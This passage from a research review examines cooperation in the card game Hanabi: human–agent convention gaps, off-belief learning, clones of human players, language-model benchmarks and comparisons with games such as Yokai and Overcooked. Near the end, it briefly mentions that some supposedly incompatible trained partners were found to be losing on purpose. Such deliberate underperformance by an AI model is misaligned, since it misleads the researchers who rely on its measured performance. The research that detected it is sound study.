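| – with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| – with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| Rule-based agents with each other | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-belief agents, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
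| Off-belief agents, level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| Off-belief agents, level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| Off-belief agents, level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| Off-belief agents, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Human pairs make many plays that look reckless if the hints are read literally, but very few of these plays fail. On the same turns, the card with the lowest predicted failure rate would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as the card they played, so they aren't simply choosing the card that looks safest. Rule-based agents mostly avoid such plays. In 82% of their plays, literal information already guaranteed that the card would fit.

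How often people's plays failed depended on which of the three AI partners gave the hints. Full and Intentional choose hints to prompt a particular action from the person, and Full also interprets the person's hints as instructions to play or discard. Outer gives informative hints without accounting for how the person will act on them. People took about the same literal risk with all three, but their plays failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. The same people also had larger gaps with Full and Intentional than with Outer, so differences between groups of players don't fully explain the result. Two people made 53% of the human plays, but weighting everyone equally lowers the overall gap only from 16.4 to 14.6.

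This suggests one reason machine-only tests predict so little. Agents that only play cards they are certain about can score reasonably well together without interpreting a partner's intentions. A human partner, however, will interpret the hints an agent gives.

### What a gap does not show

A large gap doesn't mean good play. Intentional almost never played a card that could fail, so the gap on its own plays was zero. Full's gap was +16.9, but 15.4% of its plays failed. The gap also doesn't account for much of what determines the score, such as discards. Under strict scoring, people with AI partners averaged 7.2 points and the rule-based pairs averaged 10.7, although the people had a much larger gap.

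A positive gap also doesn't prove that two players share a convention. If a partner tends to hint at playable cards, hinted cards will fit more often than the literal prediction implies. In one simulation, a rule-based player that always played the hinted card had a gap of +15.5 points with such a partner. The gap doesn't show whether a player understands hints as requests, follows a fixed rule or has noticed a statistical pattern.

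A gap of zero is just as ambiguous. It may mean that the partner's choices gave no extra information, that the player took no risks, or that two opposite effects cancelled out. For example, when a level 1 off-belief agent played with a level 5 agent, the overall gap on its plays was +0.1 points, but the gap for cards that no hint had touched was −19.5.

The comparison between human pairs and the other groups is also confounded, because the games came from different sites and players, and the hanab.live community teaches H-Group's conventions. The gap might be much smaller for casual players.

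### Hints that point to a different card

In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (October 2026), Fukushima and Puphal looked for the situations in which people and off-belief agents differ. They divided the same human games and level 5's games by what the partner had just done. "Share" is the percentage of all plays in each situation.

| The card was played right after | Share: people | Share: level 5 | Gap: people | Gap: level 5 |
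|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colour hint that touched it | 29.0% | 40.4% | +40.9 | +40.3 |
| A rank hint that touched it | 24.5% | 24.3% | +20.1 | +11.9 |
| A colour hint that touched another card | 2.6% | 0.3% | +61.3 | +13.7 |
| A rank hint that touched another card | 1.3% | 0.2% | +41.1 | +10.3 |

People and level 5 are almost equal in the most common case, when a colour hint means "play this card". They differ most on hints that point to a card the hint doesn't touch. Suppose a player points out their partner's only 3 when no stack is ready for one. The hint makes sense if the partner also holds the missing 2 and should play that first. This is a two-player move similar to the finesse, and it requires the partner to play a card that no hint has touched.

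Fukushima and Puphal found 193 plays in which a person played an untouched card right after a colour hint about a different card. Based on literal information alone, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. Level 5 hardly ever makes such plays. The researchers suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to develop this kind of hint because it interprets past actions in a fixed way.

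The difference isn't due to skill, since level 5 averages 24.2 points and the people in these games averaged 18.5. The pattern also appears in the two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released, where the gap after a colour hint to another card was +48.9. Those games come from the same site, so this confirms the result only for that community of players. Even pairs with little recorded history together had an overall gap of about +22. They could rely on conventions that both had learned elsewhere.

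Fukushima and Puphal tested how many points the convention is worth to level 5, since a large gap in one situation doesn't show this. They stopped both players from playing a card immediately after a colour hint had touched it. The average score fell by 2.03 points, but many of the blocked plays were made a turn later. In another test, they blocked eight types of play one at a time, which lowered the score by a total of 0.77 points. Blocking all eight at once lowered it by 1.84 points, presumably because the agents could no longer replace one signal with another.

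### What clones of human players keep

Many tests use clones in place of people, so it matters whether a clone learns these rarer conventions. Fukushima and Puphal trained one clone on 1,700 of the human games and another, for comparison, on a similar number of games played by level 5. The clone trained on human games scored zero in every game with a copy of itself, so they measured it in 500 games with a level 5 partner and counted only the clone's plays.

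The human clone had learned the common convention. When it played its newest card straight after a colour hint to that card, the gap was +59.9 points, close to level 5's +56.8. But after a colour hint to a different card, its gap was −5.7, compared with +61.3 for people. The clone had learned that people sometimes play their newest card without any hint to it, but not when they do so. When the clone made such plays, 95.5% of them failed, though there were few of them.

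The researchers think the clone saw too few plays of untouched cards, which make up less than 2% of the training data. The clone of level 5 kept most of its model's pattern with the same amount of data, so the training method itself seems to work.

The choice of partner weakens this test. Level 5 seldom uses a hint to point to a different card, so a person who expected such hints would lose lives too. The clone of level 5 did better on untouched newest cards with the same partner, but it had never learned to expect these hints. Games with real hanab.live players would show whether the clone failed to learn the convention or just lacked a partner who uses it.

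The result also can't be applied directly to the human proxies of Dizdarević and colleagues, which Fukushima and Puphal did not test. Fukushima and Puphal's clones of level 5 became more faithful as the number of games rose from 1,858 to 20,000. The proxies had far more data and further training, so they may have learned the rare conventions too. The existing checks on the proxies rely on overall averages and could easily miss a failure to learn those conventions.

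## How do language models cooperate in Hanabi?

Language models can play Hanabi without practice, because researchers can describe the position in words and ask for a move. In self-play, the best models of 2025 averaged about 15 to 18 points under lenient scoring, well below trained agents. Their results with other partners range from respectable to very poor, depending on the partners, the prompt and the scoring rule. A language model may have been trained on descriptions of human conventions, unlike an agent that has learned only from its own games. But it can't determine which of those conventions its partner will follow, and newer models still often guess.

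### Seventeen models and three prompts

Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025. Eight were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Each model played ten self-play games at each team size from two to five, with the same ten decks as every other model and with lenient scoring. The researchers compared three prompts:

- **Watson (bare state)** describes the table, the discard pile and the teammates' cards. It also lists the colours and ranks that hints have directly given each player.
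- **Sherlock (supplied deductions)** adds a list of what each card could still be after all the hints so far. It also gives general strategy advice and tells the model to calculate probabilities before it chooses a move.
- **Mycroft (self-kept memory)** removes the supplied deductions. The model writes down what it thinks each player knows, and gets these notes back on its next turn along with the previous position, its move and its reasons.

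Suppose a player holds a yellow 5 and a red 1, and a teammate points out the red card. Under Watson, the player is told that the second card is red. Under Sherlock, the player is also told that the first card is not red. Under Mycroft, the player has to work that out and keep it in its notes.

With the bare state, the reasoning models generally averaged more than 13 points and the others less than 10. With supplied deductions, Grok-3-mini had the highest averages with three players (18.0) and four (17.4), and o3 scored slightly higher than Grok-3-mini with two and five. Ten games are too few to rank models this close together. If their scores vary as much as those of the rule-based bots in Canaan and colleagues' tests, an average over ten games has a standard error of up to 1.5 points.

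Some of the weaker models' mistakes had little to do with cooperation. One played a green 5 when the green stack was at 2, arguing that this would add three points, although the prompt included the rule that stacks must go up in order.

Hayler and colleagues object that the best scores depend on deductions supplied to the models and on lenient scoring. Strict scoring would probably lower some models' scores more than others'. Gemini 2.5 Pro played aggressively until it had one life left and sometimes lost that too, while Grok-3-mini consistently avoided losing lives.

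### What the prompts change

The table shows how the average score changed between prompts for nine of the 17 models.

| Model | Bare state → supplied deductions | Supplied deductions → self-kept memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | +2.9 | −3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | +4.4 | – |
| Grok-3-mini (reasoning) | about +2.5 | −2.1 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | +0.6 | −3.7 |
| o3 (reasoning) | – | −1.2 |
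| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | −2.4 | – |
| Grok-3 | −3.9 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −4.1 | – |

The longer prompt helped the reasoning models but made all the others except Mistral Medium 3 play worse. Ramesh and colleagues found that the weaker models could follow a simple rule such as "always play the safe move" but struggled when they also had to calculate probabilities.

Sherlock also adds advice and instructions, so the lists of possible cards may not be what helped the reasoning models. In a separate test, Grok-3-mini played the same five-player deck ten times with each of several prompts. It averaged 12.2 with the bare state, 14.5 with a prompt from another benchmark that includes these deductions, and 16.1 with Sherlock. Removing the deductions from the other benchmark's prompt raised its average to 15.4, so the test provides no evidence that the lists themselves were useful. However,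 the test covered only one model and one deck, and a single game that ended at 3 points accounts for much of the bare state's low average.

The drop with self-kept memory suggests that part of the difficulty is keeping track of what each player knows. A player that has lost track of what its teammates know can't choose good hints for them, however well it understands their intentions. Ramesh and colleagues had o4-mini compare its own notes and Grok-3-mini's with the true state of knowledge in five-player games. On a scale from 0 to 1, Grok-3-mini's notes were rated 0.46 and o4-mini's 0.25. These ratings are only a rough guide because o4-mini was also the judge.

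Training on Hanabi helps a great deal. Ramesh and colleagues took Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and trained it by reinforcement learning on positions from o3's games, with a language model's ratings of the possible moves as the reward. With supplied deductions, its average rose from about 4.8 to 12.3 on decks that it had not seen in training, about three points below o4-mini. (It also improved on some tasks outside Hanabi.)

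### Teams of two different models

Ramesh and colleagues also put one Grok-3-mini in teams with one to four copies of o4-mini, all with self-kept memory. In self-play with this prompt, Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 and o4-mini 11.3. The mixed teams scored between these two averages. In five-player games, where Grok-3-mini took a fifth of the turns, it raised the team's score by about 1.7 points.

This result is very different from the 2019 cross-tables, in which trained agents that averaged 20 points or more with copies of themselves often scored almost nothing with each other. The two models even came from different companies. Ramesh and colleagues treat the result as preliminary evidence that language models cooperate more flexibly than trained agents.

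Lenient scoring makes the contrast look larger than it is, because the 2019 tables gave zero to any team that lost its third life. The models could also get an in-between score without understanding each other's conventions. The rule-based bots IGGI and Piers play well together because both take hints literally, and two language models that rely mostly on literal information would also avoid the worst misunderstandings. Ramesh and colleagues tested only this pair of models, so it isn't clear how general the result is.

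### Why DeepSeek-R1 has such different scores

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, shows how much a score depends on the test. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPIN-Bench*, included Hanabi in a wider set of planning and social reasoning tasks, and Dizdarević and colleagues tested the model with their human proxies, the agents trained to imitate players on hanab.live. These are its two-player results:

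| Test | Partner | Scoring | Games | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and colleagues | Own copy | Lenient | 10 | 14.2 |
| SPIN-Bench | Own copy | Lenient | Probably 3 to 5 | 6.0 |
| Dizdarević and colleagues, basic prompt | Human proxies | Strict | 100 | 5.43 |
| The same, with H-Group's conventions in the prompt | Human proxies | Strict | 100 | 9.91 |

Sample size is the most likely reason for the gap between the first two rows. Ramesh and colleagues complain that SPIN-Bench doesn't state how many games it used, but 43 of the 44 Hanabi averages on its website are multiples of 0.2, as they would be with five games each. The exception is one of DeepSeek-R1's four averages (6.0, 16.0, 11.3 and 13.0 for two to five players), which would all fit three games each. The model's ten-point jump between two and three players also looks more like chance than a real effect of team size.

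One or two failed games would greatly affect such a small sample. Yao and colleagues give a model ten retries after an illegal move and count the game as lost if they all fail. Ramesh and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek's models sometimes answered in the wrong format, which may have caused such failures.

Both tests used lenient scoring, so the scoring rule can't explain that gap, but it does affect the results with the proxies. DeepSeek-R1's median score with them was zero for both prompts, so the team lost its third life in at least half of the games. With H-Group's conventions in the prompt, the mean was 9.91, so the games that the team didn't lose must have averaged about 20 points or more. At most about 60% of the games can have scored zero, because the maximum score is 25. If the lost games had reached eight points on average before they ended, lenient scoring would have raised the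 overall mean to about 14, close to the self-play result of Ramesh and colleagues.

The prompt clearly matters with two-player proxies. Adding a description of H-Group's conventions raised the average score by 4.5 points with the same partners and scoring, too much to be chance over 100 games. The description made almost no difference with three players, where the averages were 14.38 and 14.62 and the median was 18 both times. The prompt is a less likely reason for the low SPIN-Bench score, because SPIN-Bench's prompt gives the model more information than the bare state, and Grok-3-mini did better with it.

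The partners probably matter too, but these tests can't show how much. Measuring their effect would require self-play games with the same prompts and strict scoring as the games with proxies.

### Can a model explain its partner's hint?

Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-HANABI*, tried to measure whether models understand each other, not just how many points they score. They tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025 in five-player self-play, with 30 to 50 games each. For every hint, they collected three written statements:

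1. The player giving the hint explains the reason for it.
2. The player receiving it says what the hint was meant to convey.
3. The player giving the hint predicts how the other will interpret it.

A language model then judges how well the statements match. The first-order score compares what the hinter meant with how the teammate interpreted the hint, and the second-order score compares the teammate's interpretation with the one the hinter expected. For example, a player might point out a teammate's red 1 so that the teammate will play it. If the teammate thinks the hint means to save the card, the first-order score is low, but the second-order score is high if the hinter expected that misreading.

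All 14 models had higher first-order than second-order scores. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 87 and 68 out of 100. Across the models, the game score correlated more strongly with the first-order score (0.76) than with the second-order score (0.58). Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner correctly matters more than predicting the partner's interpretation.

Fourteen models are too few to support that comparison. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.4 to 0.9 for the first correlation and from about 0.1 to 0.85 for the second. A more capable model is also likely to do better at everything, including explaining hints and counting cards. Since both players are copies of one model, they may agree because they have the same tendencies rather than because either has inferred the other's reasoning.

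The game scores are not comparable with those of the other studies. DeepSeek-R1 came first with 30 on a 100-point scale, or 7.5 out of 25. Its games and those of three other models lasted 26 turns on average, the highest average of any model. A five-player game starts with 30 cards in the deck, so a game that stops after 26 turns ends before the deck runs out. DeepSeek-R1's scores also stayed between 6 and 9 points, and a turn limit would explain this better than lost lives.

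### Cat and Dog

A full game of Hanabi requires several skills, so a low score doesn't show which one a player lacks. Hayler and colleagues therefore tested language models mainly on small games that each isolate one coordination problem. They told each model that it would play with independently developed partners.

One of the games is Cat and Dog, which Hu and colleagues had used to explain off-belief learning. Bob has to guess which animal is on Alice's side of a wall, and she can signal to him with a lamp. The results for the team are:

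| What Alice does | What Bob does | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the game | – | 1 |
| Removes the wall, for 5 points | Names the animal he sees | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Signals with the lamp | Reads the signal as she meant it | 10 |
| Signals with the lamp | Reads it the other way round | −10 |
| Signals with the lamp | Declines to guess | 0.5 |

Let q be the probability that Bob reads the lamp as Alice intends. If he guesses, signalling is worth

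10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

on average. This is more than the 5 points for removing the wall only if q is above 0.75. Strangers have no reason to prefer "on means cat" to "on means dog", so q is 0.5 and signalling is worth nothing on average. Alice should remove the wall.

Many models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, found "no inherent reason" to prefer either code but chose "on means cat", reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on means dog" the natural convention, reasoning that a light is an active warning. It guessed wrong, and the team lost 10 points. GPT-5.2 never considered declining to guess, which would have earned a safe half point. Guessing is better only if q, the probability of guessing correctly, is above 0.525.

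Gemini 3 Pro used the same code every time, so it could coordinate with copies of itself. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the lamp on for both animals, so Bob could learn nothing from it even if he knew the code.

Newer and more capable models are not reliably better. Hayler and colleagues asked each model for Alice's move 100 times from the same position and counted how often it removed the wall. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, did so about 75% of the time. These are the results for three models from 2026, at three settings for how much reasoning they do before answering:

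| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped all three models, especially Claude Opus 5, but GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse than its predecessor. More reasoning tended to lower the scores of two smaller models, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, because they more often imagined a shared convention that did not exist. The small model Qwen3-14B removed the wall more than 95% of the time when it saw a dog.

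Hayler and colleagues then told some models that their partner was an identical copy. This gives a model good reason to use the lamp if it always picks the same code. GPT-5.2 now removed the wall only about 5% of the time, but it turned the lamp on for both animals, acting as if it and its copy shared a code when it had none.

These failures may occur because a model reasons badly about its partner's beliefs, or because it doesn't notice that the two have never agreed on a code. Hayler and colleagues think both contribute and don't claim to separate them. Language models did much better in another of the team's games, in which a player helps a partner identify a card by showing a different one, for instance one of the same colour. In that game, both players already know what the useful signals mean, and the models often chose the same hints as people.

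### Shared written principles

Hayler and colleagues propose an equivalent of Other-Play for language models, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. It is a short text that every developer adds to the prompt, and it contains general principles, none specific to a particular game.

Their hand-written version rules out actions that depend on an arbitrary convention. It has the model check whether a different but equivalent code could replace its signal, and whether two players in identical positions could swap roles. In Cat and Dog, the first check rules out the lamp, because "on means cat" and "on means dog" would work equally well. In a second version, found by automatic search, the model is instructed to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason.

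Language models solved Cat and Dog with the hand-written principles. In one test, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played as Alice and Bob in all 16 pairings, with five games per pairing. Without the principles, the average score was 3.3 points. Adding examples of good coordination from other games raised it to 4.3, but some pairs still failed. With the principles, every pair scored 5 in every game.

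The principles can also make models too cautious. In a version with ten rounds, players can try out a code, see whether it works and use it from then on. Playing with a copy of itself without the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 out of 100 points in this version. With the principles, it took the safe 5 points in every round and scored 50. This kept it from learning a code within a few rounds, which for people is one of the easier parts of playing with a stranger.

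Hayler and colleagues also tried a miniature Hanabi with three colours, three ranks, three hint tokens and one life. The maximum score is 9 points, and a team that loses its life scores zero. Pairs of language models scored well below the 7.7 points that agents reach with high-entropy training, and neither version of the principles raised their scores. Most failures happened because one player assumed a convention that the other did not.

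In one game, the yellow 1 was already on the table. GPT-5.2 held a second yellow 1, which it knew was a 1 from an earlier hint, and had just drawn a playable red 1. Gemini 3 Pro gave it the hint "1", which applied to both cards. Gemini reasoned that GPT-5.2 already knew about the older 1, so the hint would draw attention to the new one. GPT-5.2 assumed, as many human players do, that a good partner never hints at useless cards. It concluded that both 1s were playable, played the older one and lost the game. Gemini could have avoided the ambiguity by saying "red", because the red 1 was the only red card in GPT-5.2's hand.

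## How much can one game say about cooperative ability?

Hanabi tests how well players work out what teammates know and mean when everyone wants the same result, which is only one part of cooperation. Players never have a reason to compete, lie or bargain. Even within that part, success doesn't always carry over to other settings. One learned agent can move between team sizes, and training on Hanabi made a small language model better at another group task. But the training methods that do best in Hanabi don't do best in Yokai, another cooperative card game.

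### What the game leaves out

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) places Hanabi under coordination with new partners who have purely common interests. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) give a wider account in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which divides cooperative ability into four parts. Hanabi covers some of the first two and little of the others:

| Part | What it involves | In Hanabi |
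|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Predicting others, and knowing what they believe and want | Beliefs and intentions matter, but everyone wants the same thing |
| Communication | Sharing information and judging what others share | A small supply of hints, which are always true |
| Commitment | Making promises or threats that others can believe | Absent |
| Institutions | Norms and rules that support cooperation | Informal conventions only |

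We can't tell from an agent's normal Hanabi score how it would act if players' interests conflicted. Suppose each player scored only the cards they played themselves. Giving a hint would use up a turn and earn the giver nothing, so a selfish player would leave the hints to others. If everyone did that, nobody would know what to play. An agent that averages 24 points under the normal rules might be generous or selfish in this version.

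Players in this version could also gain by lying if the rules allowed it. If Ann and Ben each held a red 1, only the first to play it would score, so Ann might tell Ben that his was a 4. Real Hanabi forbids false hints, and its shared score removes the motive to give them, so an agent never has to decide whom to trust.

Ann and Ben could do better by agreeing to take turns giving hints, but Ben needs some reason to believe that Ann will return the favour once she has had her hint. They therefore need to be able to bargain and make commitments. Real Hanabi players don't need either ability, because nobody gains by breaking an agreement that helps the team.

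Hanabi also forbids free conversation. In the miniature game that GPT-5.2 lost by playing a useless yellow 1, it could have avoided the mistake by asking, "Do you mean the new card?" People settle many misunderstandings this way. Researchers chose Hanabi because the ban makes implied meaning important, but the ban also means a score can't show whether an agent knows when to ask a question or how to explain itself.

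Hanabi involves little division of labour. All players can take the same kinds of action, and their hands differ only by chance. In a kitchen, by contrast, one person might chop while another serves, and they have to decide who does what.

Finally, the goal in Hanabi is known and never changes, whereas an assistant often has to find out what a person wants and notice when they change their mind. Hanabi poses a small version of this problem, because some people play for a perfect game and others for a high average score, but researchers rarely test whether an agent can tell which of these its partner wants.

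### Changing the number of players

The easiest way to test generality is to change the number of players in Hanabi. The rules stay almost the same, but the best strategy changes, and the ranking of agents can change too. In the 2019 results, the hat-code bot WTFWThat came last with two players and first with three or more. Dizdarević and colleagues tested six methods trained within their data limit, with both two and three players. The best response to a clone came first with two players but third with three, while the method used to build the human proxies rose from fourth to first.

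Most learned agents can't change team size at all, because the format of their observations and their list of actions both change when a player joins. Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, solved this by putting the game into words. Their agent, R3D2, works as follows:

1. A template describes the tokens, lives, stacks, hints and visible hands. An extra player adds some text but leaves the rest as it was.
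2. A small pretrained language model turns this description into a list of numbers, f(s). A second one does the same for each legal action, such as "reveal blue 2", and gives g(a).
3. The agent combines the two lists to estimate how good each action is, and takes the best one.

In the simplest design of this kind, the estimate is

Q(s, a) = f(s) · g(a)

where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. R3D2 adds a memory and further layers. Because it rates actions one at a time, it doesn't matter how many there are.

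Sudhakar and colleagues then formed teams that mixed agents trained at the team's size with agents trained at other sizes. The agents cooperated well at sizes they had never played, and those trained in larger games generally adapted better than those trained in smaller ones. A version trained on all four sizes, with no more training in total, was competitive with agents trained on a single size. Another version read the same text but chose from a fixed list of actions. It transferred less well, so the text alone does not explain the result.

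R3D2 scores lower than specialised agents in exchange for this flexibility. Ramesh and colleagues put its self-play averages at 20 or more with two to four players and about 18 with five, while the best specialised agents average above 24 at every player count. But R3D2 learned by ordinary self-play, without being trained to play with unfamiliar partners, and two-player agents from separate runs still scored about as well together as with copies of themselves. Sudhakar and colleagues think this is because swapping two colours changes only a few words of the text, so the agent treats the two positions alike. However, they trained only three agents per method.

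These tests all use Hanabi with the same deck, hints and goal. A harder test would change what the hints mean. Dizdarević and colleagues suggest extending their challenge to variants such as one with "rainbow" cards, which usually count as every colour when someone gives a hint.

### Do methods keep their ranking in other games?

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse et al., 2021) introduced fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a varied population of self-play agents. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup in a small kitchen, the resulting agent scored higher with people than one trained with a clone of human players, and people preferred it. In two-player Hanabi with human proxies, an agent trained as the best response to a clone scored higher, with 19.41 points to 14.01 for fictitious co-play.

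The comparison is loose, because one experiment used people and the other used proxies, and the Hanabi result for fictitious co-play comes from a single training run. Still, the reversal has a plausible explanation. *OvercookedV2* (2025) traces most failures with new partners in the original Overcooked to poor coverage of the possible situations. An agent that has only practised with its own copy may never have seen a partner stand in the wrong place, so it doesn't know how to respond. Agents that also trained on such situations cooperated well even though they had trained separately. Fictitious co-play provides this kind of variety, but in Hanabi an agent also has to understand what its partner's hints mean, and it can't learn that just by seeing more situations.

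High-entropy training also helps in Overcooked, but not in Yokai. Forkel and colleagues found that cross-play in some kitchens kept improving as the entropy coefficient rose to 0.50, ten times the value they used for two-player Hanabi.

*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto et al., 2026) turns the game Yokai into a test because the best methods had almost reached the ceiling for cross-play in Hanabi. Players try to arrange 16 face-down cards so that each of the four colours forms one connected group. On each turn, a player looks privately at two cards, moves one, and then either turns over a hint card or places one on any card that has no hint yet. Each hint card shows one or more colours, but a player may place it on a card of a colour it doesn't show.

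Players can communicate through their moves, as in Hanabi. Suppose Ann and Ben both know a certain card is blue. Ann looks at another card and then moves the blue one next to it. Ben can infer that the other card is probably blue too, although he has never seen it.

A player can also end the game at the start of a turn. If the cards are grouped correctly, the team scores

S = 5 × (hint cards still face down) + 2 × (hint cards turned over but not placed) + (correct hints) − (wrong hints)

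Suppose a team has placed two of its four hint cards correctly and left the other two face down. Ending now would score 12 points if the groups are right. Playing on until all four are placed correctly would score 4. If a loss counts as zero and the team would be sure to win by playing on, ending now scores more on average whenever the chance of being right is above one third. A good player therefore has to judge how much the team knows.

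Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested Other-Play, off-belief learning and high-entropy training in a different cooperative game. Agents trained with each method scored lower with partners from other training runs than with copies of themselves. They were also worse at judging when to end the game, and their networks held less accurate information about the hidden cards. The best methods in Hanabi were not the best in this game.

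The Yokai results are the clearest evidence that the ranking of methods in Hanabi may be specific to Hanabi, but they have weaknesses. A turn in Yokai has about 1,000 to 3,000 possible actions, compared with 20 in two-player Hanabi, so agents may do badly because the game is hard to learn. Researchers have also had years to tune off-belief learning for Hanabi, and this was its first use in another game. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores is stronger evidence than the scores alone, because slow learning would lower both scores.

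### How a method can fit the benchmark

In 2019, Bard and colleagues could not say whether the Bayesian Action Decoder was a better method in general or "just being good at Hanabi", because it had been tried only on two-player Hanabi and one small artificial game. Several features of Hanabi make it easy for a method to fit that game specifically.

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which in Hanabi are just the colour swaps. In Yokai, the cards also have positions on the table, so two training runs might learn to collect blue cards on different sides. Ruhdorfer and colleagues therefore gave Other-Play the board's rotations as well as the colour swaps, and they note that listing every symmetry of a complex game is usually impractical.

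Off-belief learning benefits from Hanabi's rule that hints must be true. Its first level assumes that past moves were random, and in Hanabi even a random player's hint gives reliable information about the cards. In Yokai, a random player might place any hint on any card, so its hints would give no information about the colours. The method therefore probably has a weaker start there.

Hanabi software also keeps track of the hints for players by default. In Yokai, players have to remember which cards they have seen and follow those cards as they move. Language models' scores dropped when they had to keep their own notes, which suggests that this help matters in Hanabi.

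Language models may have another advantage, because Hanabi's conventions are on the internet. DeepSeek-R1's average score with human proxies in two-player games nearly doubled when the prompt described H-Group's conventions. A model that has seen such guides in training could recall a convention such as the finesse without working out why it makes sense. That recall is useful with people who have read the same guides, but it wouldn't help in a game that nobody has written about.

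Researchers can also fit a method's settings to the game. Hu and colleagues imagined designers who must agree on a method before they know the game, but researchers usually adjust their methods by looking at Hanabi scores. High-entropy training partly avoids this problem, because its entropy setting can be chosen without knowing the game in advance. Forkel and colleagues suggest training several agents at each setting, and raising it until the agents score as well with each other as with copies of themselves. In Yokai, however, this rule produces agents that cooperate reliably but play badly.

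### Does training on Hanabi help elsewhere?

Ramesh and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B, the small language model they had trained on rated Hanabi moves. They had it play a group guessing game in which ten agents each name a whole number and have 50 rounds to make the total match a hidden target. The agents don't know each other's guesses or how many players there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

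The task is difficult because all the agents react at once. If the total is 5 too low and all ten agents add 5, it ends up 45 too high. The group does better if some agents hold back, or if they all make smaller changes.

Ramesh and colleagues ran a 200-game test twice before the model was trained on Hanabi and twice after. The model won 61.0% and 60.5% of the games before training, and 73.0% and 71.5% after. If the games are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain runs from about 5 to 18 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real.

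It's less clear that the model became more cooperative. It also improved from 37.2% to 43.6% on the longest texts in EventQA, a test where it works alone to answer questions about events in a text. Hanabi training may have taught the model to keep track of what has happened, which would help in both tasks. Its score on a test of following instructions rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Training the same model on a similar amount of data from a single-player game would help to separate these explanations.

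The result also concerns only one language model, which already had many general skills. Agents trained from scratch on a single task seem to transfer much less. *Cross-Environment Cooperation Enables Zero-Shot Multi-Agent Coordination* reports that agents trained to cooperate on one task fail on new ones, even very similar ones. In its method, a program generates billions of kitchens and other small problems, and agents that practise on them with a single partner cooperate better with new partners, including people. Most Hanabi methods instead vary the partner or its conventions and keep the game the same.

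### The case for a single game

Hanabi is still useful for studying some questions. The deck is known and hints are true, so a program can calculate exactly how likely a card is to be playable, given the literal information, which has no equivalent in ordinary conversation. Researchers used such calculations to measure the convention gap and to show that some "incompatible" partners were losing on purpose.

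Researchers can also compare a new agent with years of earlier agents and with large records of human play, neither of which exists for a new game.

Speed is a weaker argument for using Hanabi than it used to be. Hanabi runs at about 10,000 turns a second on an ordinary processor, while Ruhdorfer and colleagues reached more than 130,000 steps a second with Yokai by running many games at once on a powerful graphics processor.

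The best argument for using Hanabi as a test is that failure can be informative even when success is not. The players share a goal, know the rules and can trust every hint. If two agents can't cooperate under these conditions, we have little reason to expect them to do better when they also face lies or competing interests.

An agent can fail at Hanabi for reasons that have nothing to do with cooperation. A language model, for instance, might miscount the discard pile or answer in the wrong format. A failure is the strongest evidence about cooperation when the same agent plays well with other partners. For example, the four-player agents that Forkel and colleagues trained with little randomness played almost perfectly with copies of themselves but scored next to nothing with each other. They clearly knew how to play, so the problem must have been their partners' conventions.

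This comparison works because only the partner changes. It would be much harder to make between different games, where the rules, scoring and difficulty of learning also change.

### What wider tests add and cost

Some newer tests vary the situation within one game. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (2024) criticises cooperation benchmarks for testing agents in the environment where they trained. It tests agents in unfamiliar kitchens as well as with unfamiliar partners. *OvercookedV2* adds hidden information and chance to the cooking game. Some of its kitchens require partners to work out how to signal to each other during the test, which is closer to the problem in Hanabi.

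Other tests combine many games. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built Melting Pot, a collection of small simulated worlds in which agents may have common or conflicting interests. Agents can practise in each world, but they are tested with partners they have not met. SPIN-Bench, the language-model test by Yao and colleagues, includes Hanabi alongside planning puzzles, competitive board games and Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and can break their promises.

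*Benchmarking Language Agents on Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Game Worlds* introduces alem, a survival game with exploration, crafting, trading and combat. Agents can talk and take on partly specialised roles, and researchers can adjust how much coordination the tasks require. Thirteen language models averaged about 6% of the maximum reward.

| Test | What it adds to Hanabi | What it costs |
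|---|---|---|
| *OvercookedV2* | Division of labour and acting at the same time | Only cooking tasks, and all players still share one reward |
| Melting Pot | Conflicting interests, in many different worlds | Agents also have to learn to see and move, which can hide their social skills |
| SPIN-Bench | Negotiation, promises and competition | Few games per task, so the scores are noisy |
| alem | Conversation, trade, partial specialisation and long tasks | Each team consists of copies of one model, so the test doesn't cover strangers |

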